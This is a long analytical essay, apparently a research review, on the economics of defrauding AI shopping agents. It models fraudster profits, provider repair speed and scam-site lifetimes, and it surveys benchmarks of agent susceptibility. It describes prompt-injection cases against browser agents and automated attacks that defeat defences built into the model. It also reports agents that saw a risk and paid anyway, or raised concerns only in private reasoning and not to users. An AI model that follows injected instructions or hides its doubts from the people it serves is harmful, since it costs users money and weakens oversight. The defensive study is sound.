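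Losing its bank accounts evidently hurt RX-Promotion but didn't put it out of business. The leaked records show that in May 2010, a complaint from Visa led an Icelandic bank to close the accounts the programme used for controlled drugs such as opiates. For twelve weeks it could not properly take payment for these drugs. It lost sales, paid large fines and made a loss in at least one month. Then its payment provider opened new accounts with banks in Azerbaijan, and by September its profit margin was above 30%.

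Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio had reached a similar conclusion in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), where they considered why criminals sold stolen card numbers and bank logins online for pennies on the dollar. If a login to an account with $2,000 in it reliably yielded $2,000, the thief would use it himself rather than sell it for $20. The low price suggests that most people who hold such a login can't get the money out, and that many sellers are cheats. A buyer who can't tell a good login from a worthless one will pay little for either, so anyone with something valuable has a reason to stay out of the market. Levchenko and colleagues noted in 2011 that this account was still untested.

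In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley then explained why the money is hard to get out. American banks have to refund consumers whose accounts thieves have emptied, and a bank can generally reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. The thief therefore needs a mule, who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by a method that can't be reversed. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule is left with the loss. Few people will do this twice, and recruiting them takes work, so a thief with a million passwords can rob only as many accounts as the available mules can handle.

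Deceived agents could be in the same position as those passwords. Suppose, as before, that a deception works on one agent in five and leaves the fraudster $40 each time, and that he can reach 100,000 agents. Now add a limit, K, on how much he can collect before banks close his accounts. His profit becomes

profit = min(r · s · g, K) − r · c − F

With K at $100,000, he reaches the limit after 12,500 agents. Reaching them costs $1,250 and finding the deception costs $5,000, so he makes $93,750, compared with $785,000 if there were no limit. It also matters much less that agents share a weakness, since he makes as much from a weakness shared by 12,500 agents as from one shared by all 100,000.

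This is a strong argument, but it establishes a limit on what each fraudster can collect, not on the total. Eight fraudsters with their own accounts could collect the whole $800,000. Total fraud stays low only if accounts and mules are scarce for fraudsters as a group, as they seem to have been for the drug sellers. The argument also depends on agents paying by methods that banks can refuse or reverse.

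### Scams that avoid the card networks

Some of the most damaging scams of recent years don't depend on merchant accounts. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts the victim for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The victims send the money themselves, in a form that their bank cannot recall. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. A shortage of willing banks has clearly not kept this kind of fraud small.

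The gangs still pay to cash out irreversible payments, because they employ money launderers to pass the takings through long chains of transactions. But victims can't dispute these payments, so they lack most of the protection that card customers have. If agents come to pay in cryptocurrency or by another irreversible method, the limit K in the formula could rise a lot.

Gressel and colleagues also described the work involved in such a scam. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders and money launderers. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with targets or built their trust. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. These are shares of staff in a single division, not shares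 of cost. The low-level workers were often captives, so their work probably made up less than 87% of the total cost.

Much of the work of low-level scammers is selecting targets, as Herley's model describes. They ask early on about a target's job, family, hobbies and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply. A fake investment website, by contrast, cost one group little more than $200.

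A scam that worked on agents could do without most of those 260 or so people, because an agent needs no courtship. This weakens the sceptics' case less than it seems to, since the courtship is there to make somebody hand over a great deal of money, often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent that buys household goods has a small budget and can't pay out more than its account allows. If each agent lost $40, a fraudster would need to deceive 1,250 of them to match one person who loses $50,000. Those 1,250 payments would probably go by card, through a merchant account that a bank can close, while the person sends cryptocurrency.

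For small purchases, then, deceiving an agent instead of a person spares the fraudster most of the labour but also loses him most of the income per victim. An agent with authority over large sums, such as one that pays a company's invoices, is more worrying. A fraudster who deceived it could receive a large payment without weeks of conversation, and he might need to succeed only once. The company's other controls, such as a second approval for payments to new suppliers, would then matter more than the agent's judgement.

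The interviews also show that a profitable gang may automate slowly. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. This seems inconsistent with the 2.5 cents per payment that Squire measured for a short sales conversation, though a courtship lasting weeks requires far more text. Gressel and colleagues expect cheaper models to change this, but they expect people to keep handling the final stage, where a mistake can waste weeks of work. The interviews are already old by the standards of the field.

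### Too many fraudsters

Even a fraudster who can find victims and collect their money has to share those victims with other fraudsters. Florêncio and Herley made this argument in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) about phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. They compared phishing to grazing on a common pasture that is open to anyone and where the grass grows back slowly. Each phisher takes as much as he can, so together they take less than a smaller number would have. Newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns only what he could earn doing something else.

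Suppose, for illustration, that each phisher makes $50,000 a year minus $40 for every phisher in the business, because they all steal the same passwords and put the same users on their guard. If there are 500 phishers, each makes $30,000 and together they make $15 million. If the alternative is a job that pays $10,000, more people will take up phishing until there are 1,000 phishers making $10,000 each, and the total falls to $10 million. Now suppose that software does most of the work, so that $2,000 a year is enough to make phishing worthwhile. The number of phishers rises to 1,200 and the total falls to $2.4 million.

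In this model, automation makes phishers poorer as a group. According to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley and Florêncio concluded that the average phisher made hundreds of dollars a year, not thousands. Herley said at the time that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs", and that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return.

The leaked pharmacy records support part of this. The median advertiser earned $292 a year from GlavMed and $428 from RX-Promotion, two programmes that anyone could join. At SpamIt, which admitted advertisers by invitation, the median was $3,320, and the average active advertiser brought in about three times as much revenue as those in the open programmes. If the pasture argument is right, restricting entry should raise incomes, although SpamIt presumably also invited the better spammers.

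Two other findings fit less well. First, the top five advertisers each earned more than $1 million within twelve months. Free entry holds down the income of the typical newcomer, but somebody with a rare skill or a large network of hijacked computers can keep earning more. Second, GlavMed and SpamIt each gained around 3,500 new customers a week, with no sign that the market was becoming saturated. Many advertisers probably earned little because they were bad at advertising, not because customers had run out.

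Nobody owns a weakness that many agents share, so any fraudster who rehearses on a rented copy of the agent may find it. In the earlier example, 100,000 agents bring in $790,000 after the cost of reaching them. If finding a deception costs each fraudster $5,000 and they divide the agents equally, fraudsters can keep entering until there are 158 of them. At that point none of them makes a profit, because together they have spent the whole $790,000 on finding deceptions. The agents still make 20,000 bad purchases, however, so competition among fraudsters leaves users no better off, with losses of at least $800,000.

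When deceptions become cheaper to find, users can lose more money even though fraudsters still make almost no profit. In the earlier market with 200 groups of agents, nobody loses money when a deception costs $5,000 to find. If the cost falls to $500, each group can support seven fraudsters. The resulting 1,400 fraudsters barely cover their costs, but users lose $800,000. Low incomes among fraudsters are therefore poor evidence that agents will be safe.

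A shared weakness differs from a pasture in that a provider can repair it everywhere at once, whereas grass gets shorter little by little. Each additional fake shop makes it more likely that somebody will notice the weakness and report it. A fraudster who had the weakness to himself might use it sparingly to avoid attention, but with 157 rivals he has a strong incentive to use it as fast as he can. Crowding could therefore end a fraud sooner, and users would lose less than $800,000 if the repair came quickly enough.

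Early evidence on how criminals use AI gives some support to the view that cheap tools draw many people into poorly paid work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of data from the cybercrime underground, finds that AI had caught on in large, low-profit schemes and trivial kinds of fraud, with little sign of wider disruption. Unskilled criminals got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed. The study covers what criminals do with AI, not what they do to other people's agents, so it is limited evidence of how profitable agents will be as victims. Criminals' use of AI can also change within months.

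### Criminals' income and everybody else's losses

The sceptics' evidence is mostly about what fraudsters earn, and society can lose far more than that. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and colleagues report that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing all spam.

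Losses to victims are harder to measure than spending on defence. ITPro's *Phishing doesn't pay, claims Microsoft* reports Florêncio and Herley's complaint that popular estimates came from surveys that averaged unverified answers. In such a survey, a few people who exaggerate can raise the total for a whole country. Payment fraud is better recorded. When Anderson and colleagues repeated their study in 2019, they found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value over seven years but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. If fraud against agents followed the same course, losses would grow as agents did more of the buying, without individual purchases becoming riskier.

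Protecting agents also has drawbacks, whether or not fraudsters prosper. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a one-sentence warning made agents safer but lost honest shops a few sales. Asking the user to approve each payment would stop more fraud but take up more of her time. A thousand fraudsters who each earn a few hundred dollars a year could be enough to make providers impose both measures on everyone.

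## The view that uniform victims are easier to protect

On this view, the similarity that lets a fraudster reuse one deception on many AI agents also makes them easier to protect, because their provider can apply one fix to all of them. If thousands of agents run on its model, the provider can notice the same fake shop in many customers' sessions. It can then block the shop for every customer, drop it from the index its agents search, add a warning to the instructions every copy receives, or retrain the model. A bank, by contrast, has to warn its customers about a new scam one by one, and many won't read the warning or will have forgotten it by the time the scam reaches them.

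Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005) proposed something similar for ordinary software in *Application Communities*. In their design, identical copies of a program share the work of watching for faults and attacks, and a copy that finds one alerts the others. The researchers calculated that 15,000 copies of the Apache web server could together watch for new faults, with each copy running 6% slower.

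Agents could raise such alarms with almost no extra effort, whereas most people who distrust a shop just leave without telling anyone. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents on scam sites stopped and reported something suspicious in 75% of runs. If 20 customers' agents visit the same fake shop, about 15 will warn their users at that rate, and about four will buy. A provider that pooled these warnings could act after 20 visits, but the fraudster in the earlier example needs 633 to break even.

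It isn't clear that any provider pools warnings like this. A fraudster who tests pages on a rented copy will also pick one that agents rarely question, and if a page fools every copy, none of them will report it. Shared detection therefore works best when the copies vary enough that they don't all make the same mistake.

### Birman and Schneider's reply to the monoculture argument

In 2007, the US Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on all its desktop computers, the kind of monoculture that Geer and colleagues had warned against. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop of experts to assess the risk and advised the Air Force to go ahead. Their reasoning appears in the workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), and in their shorter *The Monoculture Risk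 Put into Context* (2009). They argued that whether diversity helps depends on the kind of attack.

A configuration attack exploits a mistake made by whoever set up the machine. Uniformity helps because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly set one up badly. Birman and Schneider believed that such mistakes were the main weakness at the time, though they had no data to confirm it. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on the blog Schneier on Security, likewise argues that one well-guarded system is better than two managed by less expert staff. It adds that potatoes are resilient because they have hundreds of varieties, and that two operating systems are little better than one.

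A technology attack exploits an error in the software, and uniformity makes it worse because every machine has the same error. Birman and Schneider's remedy was artificial diversity, the automatic scrambling that Microsoft had built into Windows Vista, but they considered it only a partial defence. It doesn't always work, and when it does, it often stops the attack by crashing the program. It also does nothing against an attack that misuses a feature that is working as designed.

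A trust attack starts from one compromised machine and spreads to others that trust it. Diversity makes these attacks easier, because an attacker needs only one way in, and a network with many kinds of machine has more weaknesses.

The argument about configuration applies well to agents, because a provider can choose spending limits and confirmation steps more carefully than most users would. The argument about trust applies to a company that lets agents from five providers approve payments, since a fraudster needs to fool only the most gullible one. Technology attacks are the difficulty for this view. Birman and Schneider called a monoculture "a very sensible defense" when combined with automated diversity, but agents have no good equivalent of automated diversity. Scrambling a program's layout in memory defeats an attack that relies on exact addresses, but a fake shop relies on what its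 pages mean, which every copy of an agent is supposed to understand. The case for uniform agents therefore depends heavily on how fast providers can repair them.

### The race to recover the fixed cost

The reach of a deception, r, is the rate at which agents meet it multiplied by the time until someone blocks it. If a agents meet it each day and the block comes after T days, then

r = a · T

and the fraudster recovers his fixed cost only if the deception lasts at least

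T = F / (a · (s · g − c))

In the earlier example, finding the deception costs the fraudster $5,000, and he earns an average of $7.90 from each agent that encounters it. If 50 agents visit the shop each day, he breaks even after 12.7 days. If the provider blocks the deception after five days, it has reached 250 agents and brought in $1,975, so the fraudster loses $3,025. The 50 users whose agents bought something have still lost a total of at least $2,000. If the provider takes three weeks to block it, the fraudster makes a profit of $3,295.

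The fraudster can respond by attracting visitors faster. With 1,000 agents a day, he breaks even in about 15 hours, and a block after five days leaves him with a profit of $34,500.

The protection also depends on what the provider blocks. If it blocks only the shop's web address, the fraudster can cheaply put the same pages at a new one. At 50 agents a day and five days per address, he recovers his $5,000 at the third address. To make him pay for a new deception, the provider has to change the model or its instructions, or install a filter that recognises the deception wherever it appears. A deception can therefore keep working after many of the sites that carried it have been blocked. Researchers have measured in detail how long sites last, but they know very little about how long deceptions aimed at agents keep working.

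### How long fake sites survive

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour after they appeared in an industry database. Half of the sites were gone within 5.5 hours, but a minority lasted so long that the average was 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use to warn people, caught only 18.4% of them, partly because Google did not have access to the database. Sites took a median of 5.8 hours and an average of 4.5 days to be listed, and 84% of those listed were already offline by then.

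Averages like these can hide most of the harm. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company to record 4.8 million visits by potential victims to phishing pages that imitated it. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first visit to the last. Security firms detected it after nine hours, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later. About 38% of the visits came after detection. But the largest tenth of the attacks received 89% of the visits, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. A defender who removes the typical site in hours can still miss the few that make most of the money. The data are from 2018 and 2019 and cover attacks on only one company's customers.

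Fake shops, the bigger concern for an agent that buys things, last longer. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) searched newly certified websites in October 2026 and found 4,042 scams of 17 types. Four widely used protection tools together recognised 27.5% of them at first. The researchers immediately reported every site to the tools' makers and the sites' hosting companies, but 59% were still online a week later. Among the 793 shopping scams, Safe Browsing's coverage rose from 12.5% to 26.7% over the week, with a median delay of 96 hours. Across all the scams, the tools at first recognised 61% of the sites that steal passwords and 17% of the rest.

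Two other studies found similar gaps. *Anansi* (2026) identified 135 job-scam websites, of which Safe Browsing listed 15.6%. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found that web domains used in text-message scams lasted a median of 118 days, partly because scammers re-register them. If 50 agents visited a shop each day for 118 days, it would reach 5,900 agents and earn the fraudster about $41,600.

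These delays could shrink if an agent's provider ran an automated check before each purchase from an unfamiliar seller. Kaur and colleagues' detector, which runs on two small AI models, took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a site. With a check like this, T could fall from days to almost nothing for the scams the detector recognised.

### How quickly AI companies repair their agents

No one has published a figure for how long it takes, after a fraud first succeeds against one copy of an agent, to make a repair that protects the others. The nearest evidence comes from weaknesses that researchers found and reported before criminals were known to be using them.

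The best-documented case is Comet, the browser that bought from Guardio's fake Walmart. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reports in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. According to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity's Comet Browser Hacked, Massive User Data Exposed*, Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity released a fix two days later, which Brave judged inadequate. On August 13 Perplexity announced that it had solved the problem, but Brave disputed this a week later. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* adds that Perplexity released a more complete fix a day after the first. Perplexity responded quickly, but by its own account a working fix took at least 19 days. In the example with 50 agents a day, that would be about six days too late.

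OpenAI has described a process for continuously repairing its agents. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. In December, OpenAI announced that it had retrained the model behind its Atlas browser agent after its own automated tests found a new class of prompt injection. This fits the defenders' view, since one retrained model can protect every user of the product. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how long the retraining took, or how long fraudsters could have used the weakness before the tests found it.

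Smaller companies seem much slower to fix weaknesses. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers reported weaknesses in email agents to 67 suppliers. Only 22 acknowledged them, and the weaknesses remained open when the study came out. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 weaknesses in programs that connect agents to outside tools. Developers fixed some in an average of 37.3 days, and the others had been open for an average of 92.3 days.

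For comparison, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, reports that Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026. All these times are for reported flaws, not frauds in progress, and a company might move faster if its customers were losing money. But its incentive to pay for speed depends partly on who bears the loss.

### Repairs that don't last

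A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty line of code, then test that the fault is gone. A model's gullibility isn't in any one line, and retraining can make a deception less likely to work without ruling out close variations of it.

Good evidence supports this objection, at least for prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter outside the model, which checked its replies for secrets and let none through in 15,000 attacks. A provider can install such a filter for every customer at once, which supports the defenders' view. However, the secrets to look for were already known,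 while a filter on purchases would have to identify dishonest sellers.

Old weaknesses may also survive new versions. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on earlier members of a model family often worked on later ones with little change, although its researchers did not measure how often. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, note that newer attacks easily beat defences once reported to stop every attack. They ran a public competition in which all 13 models tested were vulnerable, then gave AI companies the attacks that had worked on those companies' models. This is an example of central repair, but the work is ongoing, and OpenAI expects it to remain so. Fortune quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Tech Digest reports a similar warning from Britain's National Cyber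 Security Centre.

A repair doesn't have to be permanent to deter the fraudster, though. If each repair makes him spend another $5,000, and repairs arrive every five days, the shop with 50 visitors a day never makes money. Imperfect repairs fail to deter him only if he can find a variation of the old deception for much less than the original cost.

### Copies that never receive the repair

A provider can update only the copies it controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer may publish a safer version but can't recall the old one or make people install the new one. Businesses may also stay on an old version of a hosted model because their software depends on it.

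How much this matters depends on how many such copies fraudsters can reach. Suppose a repair fully protects 90% of the 100,000 agents in the earlier example, and the fraudster can't tell which ones it missed. He still pays 10 cents to reach each agent, but now only one in 50 buys. He earns an average of 70 cents per visit after that cost, and his total profit falls from $785,000 to $65,000. The repair prevents most of the losses, but the fraud remains profitable unless the repair protects more than 98% of the agents. If he can pick out the unprotected agents in advance, the fraud may be profitable even then.

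Nobody has counted the shopping or payment agents that run on outdated models, but the concern is plausible because small suppliers respond slowly and flaws in ordinary software often go unrepaired. According to *SoK*, outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that researchers reported to them in bulk, and the share was already this low before language models. The Comet and Atlas repairs are more encouraging because each company can change its browser agent for all users. If most people shop through a few hosted products, outdated copies will be a small part of the market.

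### Frauds with no fault to repair

The view that uniform victims are easier to protect is weakest for information injection, where the agent is working as designed. A model trained to ignore news would be useless for trading. An agent that accepts a fake shop's terms while making a purchase its user requested is also doing what it was designed to do. Providers can still reduce these losses, as a one-sentence warning did in Wu and colleagues' tests. But against a well-made lie, the agent has to check the claim elsewhere, or the provider has to find the lie and block it. If providers rely on blocking, each new lie needs its own block, and they lose much of the advantage of fixing every copy of the agent at once.

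An agent that checks more strictly also refuses more honest sellers. On test websites, Kaur and colleagues' detector caught 98% of scams and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 honest sites, or about 3%. If one shop in 100 were fake, an agent using the detector for 10,000 visits would avoid 98 scams and turn away from about 310 honest shops. When the researchers ran the detector on about 550,000 live websites, it wrongly flagged only 12. The rate may have been lower because the live sites were of every kind, while the honest test sites were shops, lenders and other businesses similar to the scams. For a shopping agent, the 3% rate is probably the better guide. A provider could reduce these wrongful refusals by asking the user about a doubtful shop before rejecting it.

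Sceptics of central protection also worry about a fraudster who steals small amounts slowly enough to avoid attention. There seems to be no documented case of this against agents, but the arithmetic is plausible. Suppose that a provider acts only after 20 complaints, and that one agent in five makes the bad purchase. If the fraud takes $40 and one deceived user in ten complains, the provider acts after 200 purchases. By then the fraud has reached 1,000 agents and the fraudster has made $2,900. If the fraud takes only $4 and one deceived user in 500 complains, the provider doesn't act until the fraud has reached 50,000 agents. Each visit is worth only 70 cents, but the fraudster makes $30,000, about ten times as much. At 1,000 agents a day, this would take 50 days.

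A provider that relied on its own records could do better than one that waited for complaints. It might see thousands of customers' agents paying the same unfamiliar seller, even if no customer had noticed the $4 charge. The fraudster could spread the payments over many seller names, but he would then need more merchant accounts, which banks are reluctant to give him.

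## How often agents fall for fraud

The earlier examples assumed that a deception works on one agent in five. This success rate, s, is the easiest quantity in the fraudster's calculation to measure in a laboratory. Researchers have measured it in several ways, and their results range from almost zero to nearly 80%, largely because they tested different deceptions on models of different ages.

### Scam sites rebuilt for testing

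The fullest evidence comes from the ScamWorld tests that Wu and colleagues published in November 2026. Real scam sites disappear quickly, and an agent that visits one might send real money to criminals, so the researchers rebuilt them on their own computers. They began with about 88,000 reported addresses, recovered 9,152 complete pages from the live web and archives, and chose 363 sites in 26 languages. Many of the copies included only the first page, so they built the missing checkouts and simulated the payments. They also built 53 honest sites in the same way, to identify any agent that avoided fraud only by refusing to do anything.

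Wu and colleagues ran six models once on each of 377 scam tasks. Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. The researchers counted a run as a deception if the agent took the last step the scam needed, such as confirming a payment, even if it warned the user afterwards. Of the 2,262 runs, 492 (22%) ended in deception.

| Model | All scams | Advance-fee fraud | Investment fraud | Honest tasks completed |
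|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 10% | 11% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 15% | 32% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 17% | 32% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 20% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 27% | 58% | 100% |

The last column shows that the models that resisted fraud could still shop. GPT-5.6 Luna's score makes it look slightly more resistant than it is, because 10% of its scam runs ended with neither a payment nor a warning, mostly due to its own limitations. Excluding those runs raises the rate at which it fell for scams to about 12%.

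Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams seeking a payment, but in only 2% of those seeking passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This is more convenient for fraudsters than the reverse, because a thief with a stolen password still has to find a money mule to get the money out, while a payment is already on its way to him. But it limits the damage to users, since a stolen password may put the whole account at risk rather than a single payment.

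Deceptions were also concentrated on relatively few sites. More than half of the sites (186) fooled no model, while 13 fooled all six. If each model had made its mistakes on randomly chosen sites, about 80 sites would have fooled no model, and almost certainly none would have fooled all six. So models from six companies were failing on many of the same sites. Part of the overlap reflects the gap in success rates between payment scams and password scams, but Wu and colleagues also found that the hardest sites looked like ordinary businesses asking for an ordinary payment. A plausible address under the site's own brand more than doubled the odds of a deception.

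### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

In a separate test on the same sites, Wu and colleagues asked the agents whether each site was legitimate instead of asking them to shop. The agents recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. They wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of the honest sites, depending on the model. When carrying out a task, they had stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of runs.

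The direct question contains a hint that the shopping request doesn't, so the two results don't prove that an agent knew it was paying a fraudster. But in 45% of the deceptions, the agent mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus, after stating both sums.

Agents that voiced a concern and paid anyway usually gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any unexpected fee within it. Agents that stopped often argued that the user had never agreed to the site's terms. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes of their behavior. If the stated reasons are roughly right, the problem is partly how agents understand their authority, and better fraud detection alone wouldn't fix it.

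The 97% probably overstates how well the models understood the frauds. On a sample of 80 sites, they pointed to fake reviews, seals and similar signs almost every time, but explained how the fraud worked on only a third to a half of the sites. Some of those fake signs appeared only on scam sites, so an agent could get the right answer just by spotting them. Agents also did very little checking, opening a page of terms, reviews or contact details in only 13 of the 492 deceptions. Two of the models were allowed to consult other websites in 100 runs but never did.

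A provider that wanted to pool its agents' warnings would need to look beyond their replies. When a deceived agent had a specific concern and wrote something with its final action, it mentioned the concern only in its private reasoning in three quarters of runs.

1Password, which sells a password manager, found a similar gap when it gave agents everyday office tasks involving email, web browsing and stored passwords. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports the company's finding that models which can identify a phishing page when asked may still carry out the scam when acting as agents. Their safety scores ranged from 38% to 92%, according to 1Password's *Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM) Demo*, and some failures involved logging in to fake sites. These results fit poorly with the 2% in ScamWorld, possibly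 because looking up and entering passwords was a normal part of the job in 1Password's tests, so a request for one may have seemed less suspicious.

### What one sentence of warning does

The one-sentence reminder mentioned earlier, that some websites are scams and the agent should check before paying, worked especially well against payment scams. It cut the share of those runs that ended in deception from 34% to 2%, compared with an overall drop of 24 percentage points. The completion rate for honest tasks also fell by 3 percentage points, but that is five tasks out of 159, too few to say much about how many sales honest shops would lose.

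Wu and colleagues also told the same three models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, that their payments were real and irreversible. This had almost no net effect, because it turned 77 deceptions into warnings and 61 warnings into deceptions. The agents apparently needed a reason to suspect the seller, and being told the money was real didn't give them one.

1Password had a similar result with a longer text. The models' critical failures fell from 65 to 2 after they read a 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats. In Squire's simulated sales of free furniture, where models also played the buyers, only the buyer instructed to be guarded resisted much, and the most willing sellers still got past it by inventing names and phone numbers.

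These results support the view that uniform victims are easier to protect, because a provider could add such a warning for all its users in an afternoon. But ScamWorld is a favourable test for warnings. Its designers made sure that a warned agent could find a sign of the fraud on the page before the final step, and they had to add that sign themselves on about half of the sites. A well-made fake shop may show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive, and a fraudster who rehearses on a copy of the agent can give the copy the same warning.

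### Whether stronger models do better

ScamWorld mostly tests companies' smaller, cheaper models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest current models. Earlier work gives conflicting hints about what such a test would show.

The encouraging evidence comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an experiment run mainly at Microsoft. The researchers simulated a market in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, questioned them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by claiming awards they had never won, inventing satisfied customers, spreading scare stories about competitors or using prompt injection. They counted the payments these businesses received.

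Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful prompt injection. GPT-4o, an older model, and two small open-weight models did much worse, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the cheating business. The small models also paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented popularity. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the agents as easily manipulated, but this is true only of the weaker ones.

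All these models are now old, but the newer ones in ScamWorld still paid many of the scammers. This may be because refusing to pay on a ScamWorld site meant failing the task, whereas an agent in the marketplace that distrusted one restaurant could complete its task by ordering from another.

Bansal and colleagues also found that when several businesses sent offers, every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A fraudster whose software answers instantly could benefit from this bias without being any more convincing than an honest seller.

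In tests of deceptive web design, by contrast, larger models and longer reasoning made agents easier to fool. Designers use "dark patterns", such as a paid extra ticked in advance or a false claim that stock is running out, to steer customers into choices they didn't intend. Many of the companies that use them are real businesses, so the practice is related to fraud but overlaps with it mainly in hidden subscriptions. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks containing such designs. Within one family of models, the smallest fell for them in 38.5% of runs and the largest in 73.7%. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one case, the model dismissed a sales pop-up as marketing, then reasoned that it was a sign the product was good.

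Some of this increase probably reflects greater competence. The smallest model completed the user's task in fewer than 12% of runs, and an agent that can't reach the checkout can't accept a hidden charge there. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) likewise found that the most susceptible agents were among those that completed the most tasks. The reason hardly matters to a fraudster, who earns nothing from an agent that can't complete a payment.

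Recent models have also run simulated businesses that deal with dishonest suppliers. Epoch AI describes one such test, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages vending machines for a simulated year. The only score is the money left at the end, so the test can't separate losses caused by fraud from those caused by poor pricing or bad luck.

### Agents and people facing the same deception

ScamWorld had no human participants, and no published study seems to have tested people and agents on the same working scam sites. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether a success rate of 22% is better or much worse than the result of users relying on their own judgement.

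Two studies of dark patterns compared people with agents, and their results differ. Cuvin and colleagues had 200 people attempt their tasks without telling them about the deceptive designs. On the websites built for the study, the designs worked on people 31% of the time and on agents 60% to 79%. On copies of real websites, the figures were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, inserted their own deceptive designs into 55 real shopping, travel and similar sites. The 29 human participants fell for 32.5% of the designs and the five agents for 32% to 38%, with no statistically detectable difference.

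The two studies found almost identical results for people but different results for agents. GPT-5, which both tested, fell for 71% of the designs built for the first study but only 32% of those in the second. False signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, worked on it 89% of the time in one study and 7% in the other. Cuvin and colleagues made their designs harder after testing them on an agent, which may have tuned them to agents' weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did worse than people on the copies of real sites. The studies also used different software around the model. Guo and colleagues' participants were few, young and well educated, so more typical shoppers might have done worse relative to the agents.

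Models are clearly better than people at rejecting fraud when the task is only to give advice. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven models and 1,201 members of the public to act as investment advisers. People endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time. The models never did in their first answer, and they almost never changed that answer when the investor pressed them. The models also endorsed sound investments, such as an index fund, less often than people did (44% of the time against 78%).

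Investment fraud was one of the areas where agents did worst in ScamWorld. The comparison is loose because the models and scams were different, but it suggests that a model's good advice doesn't reliably predict how it will behave when asked to invest. Users may be better protected when they ask a model whether to buy something than when they tell it to buy.

### When the customer is the fraudster

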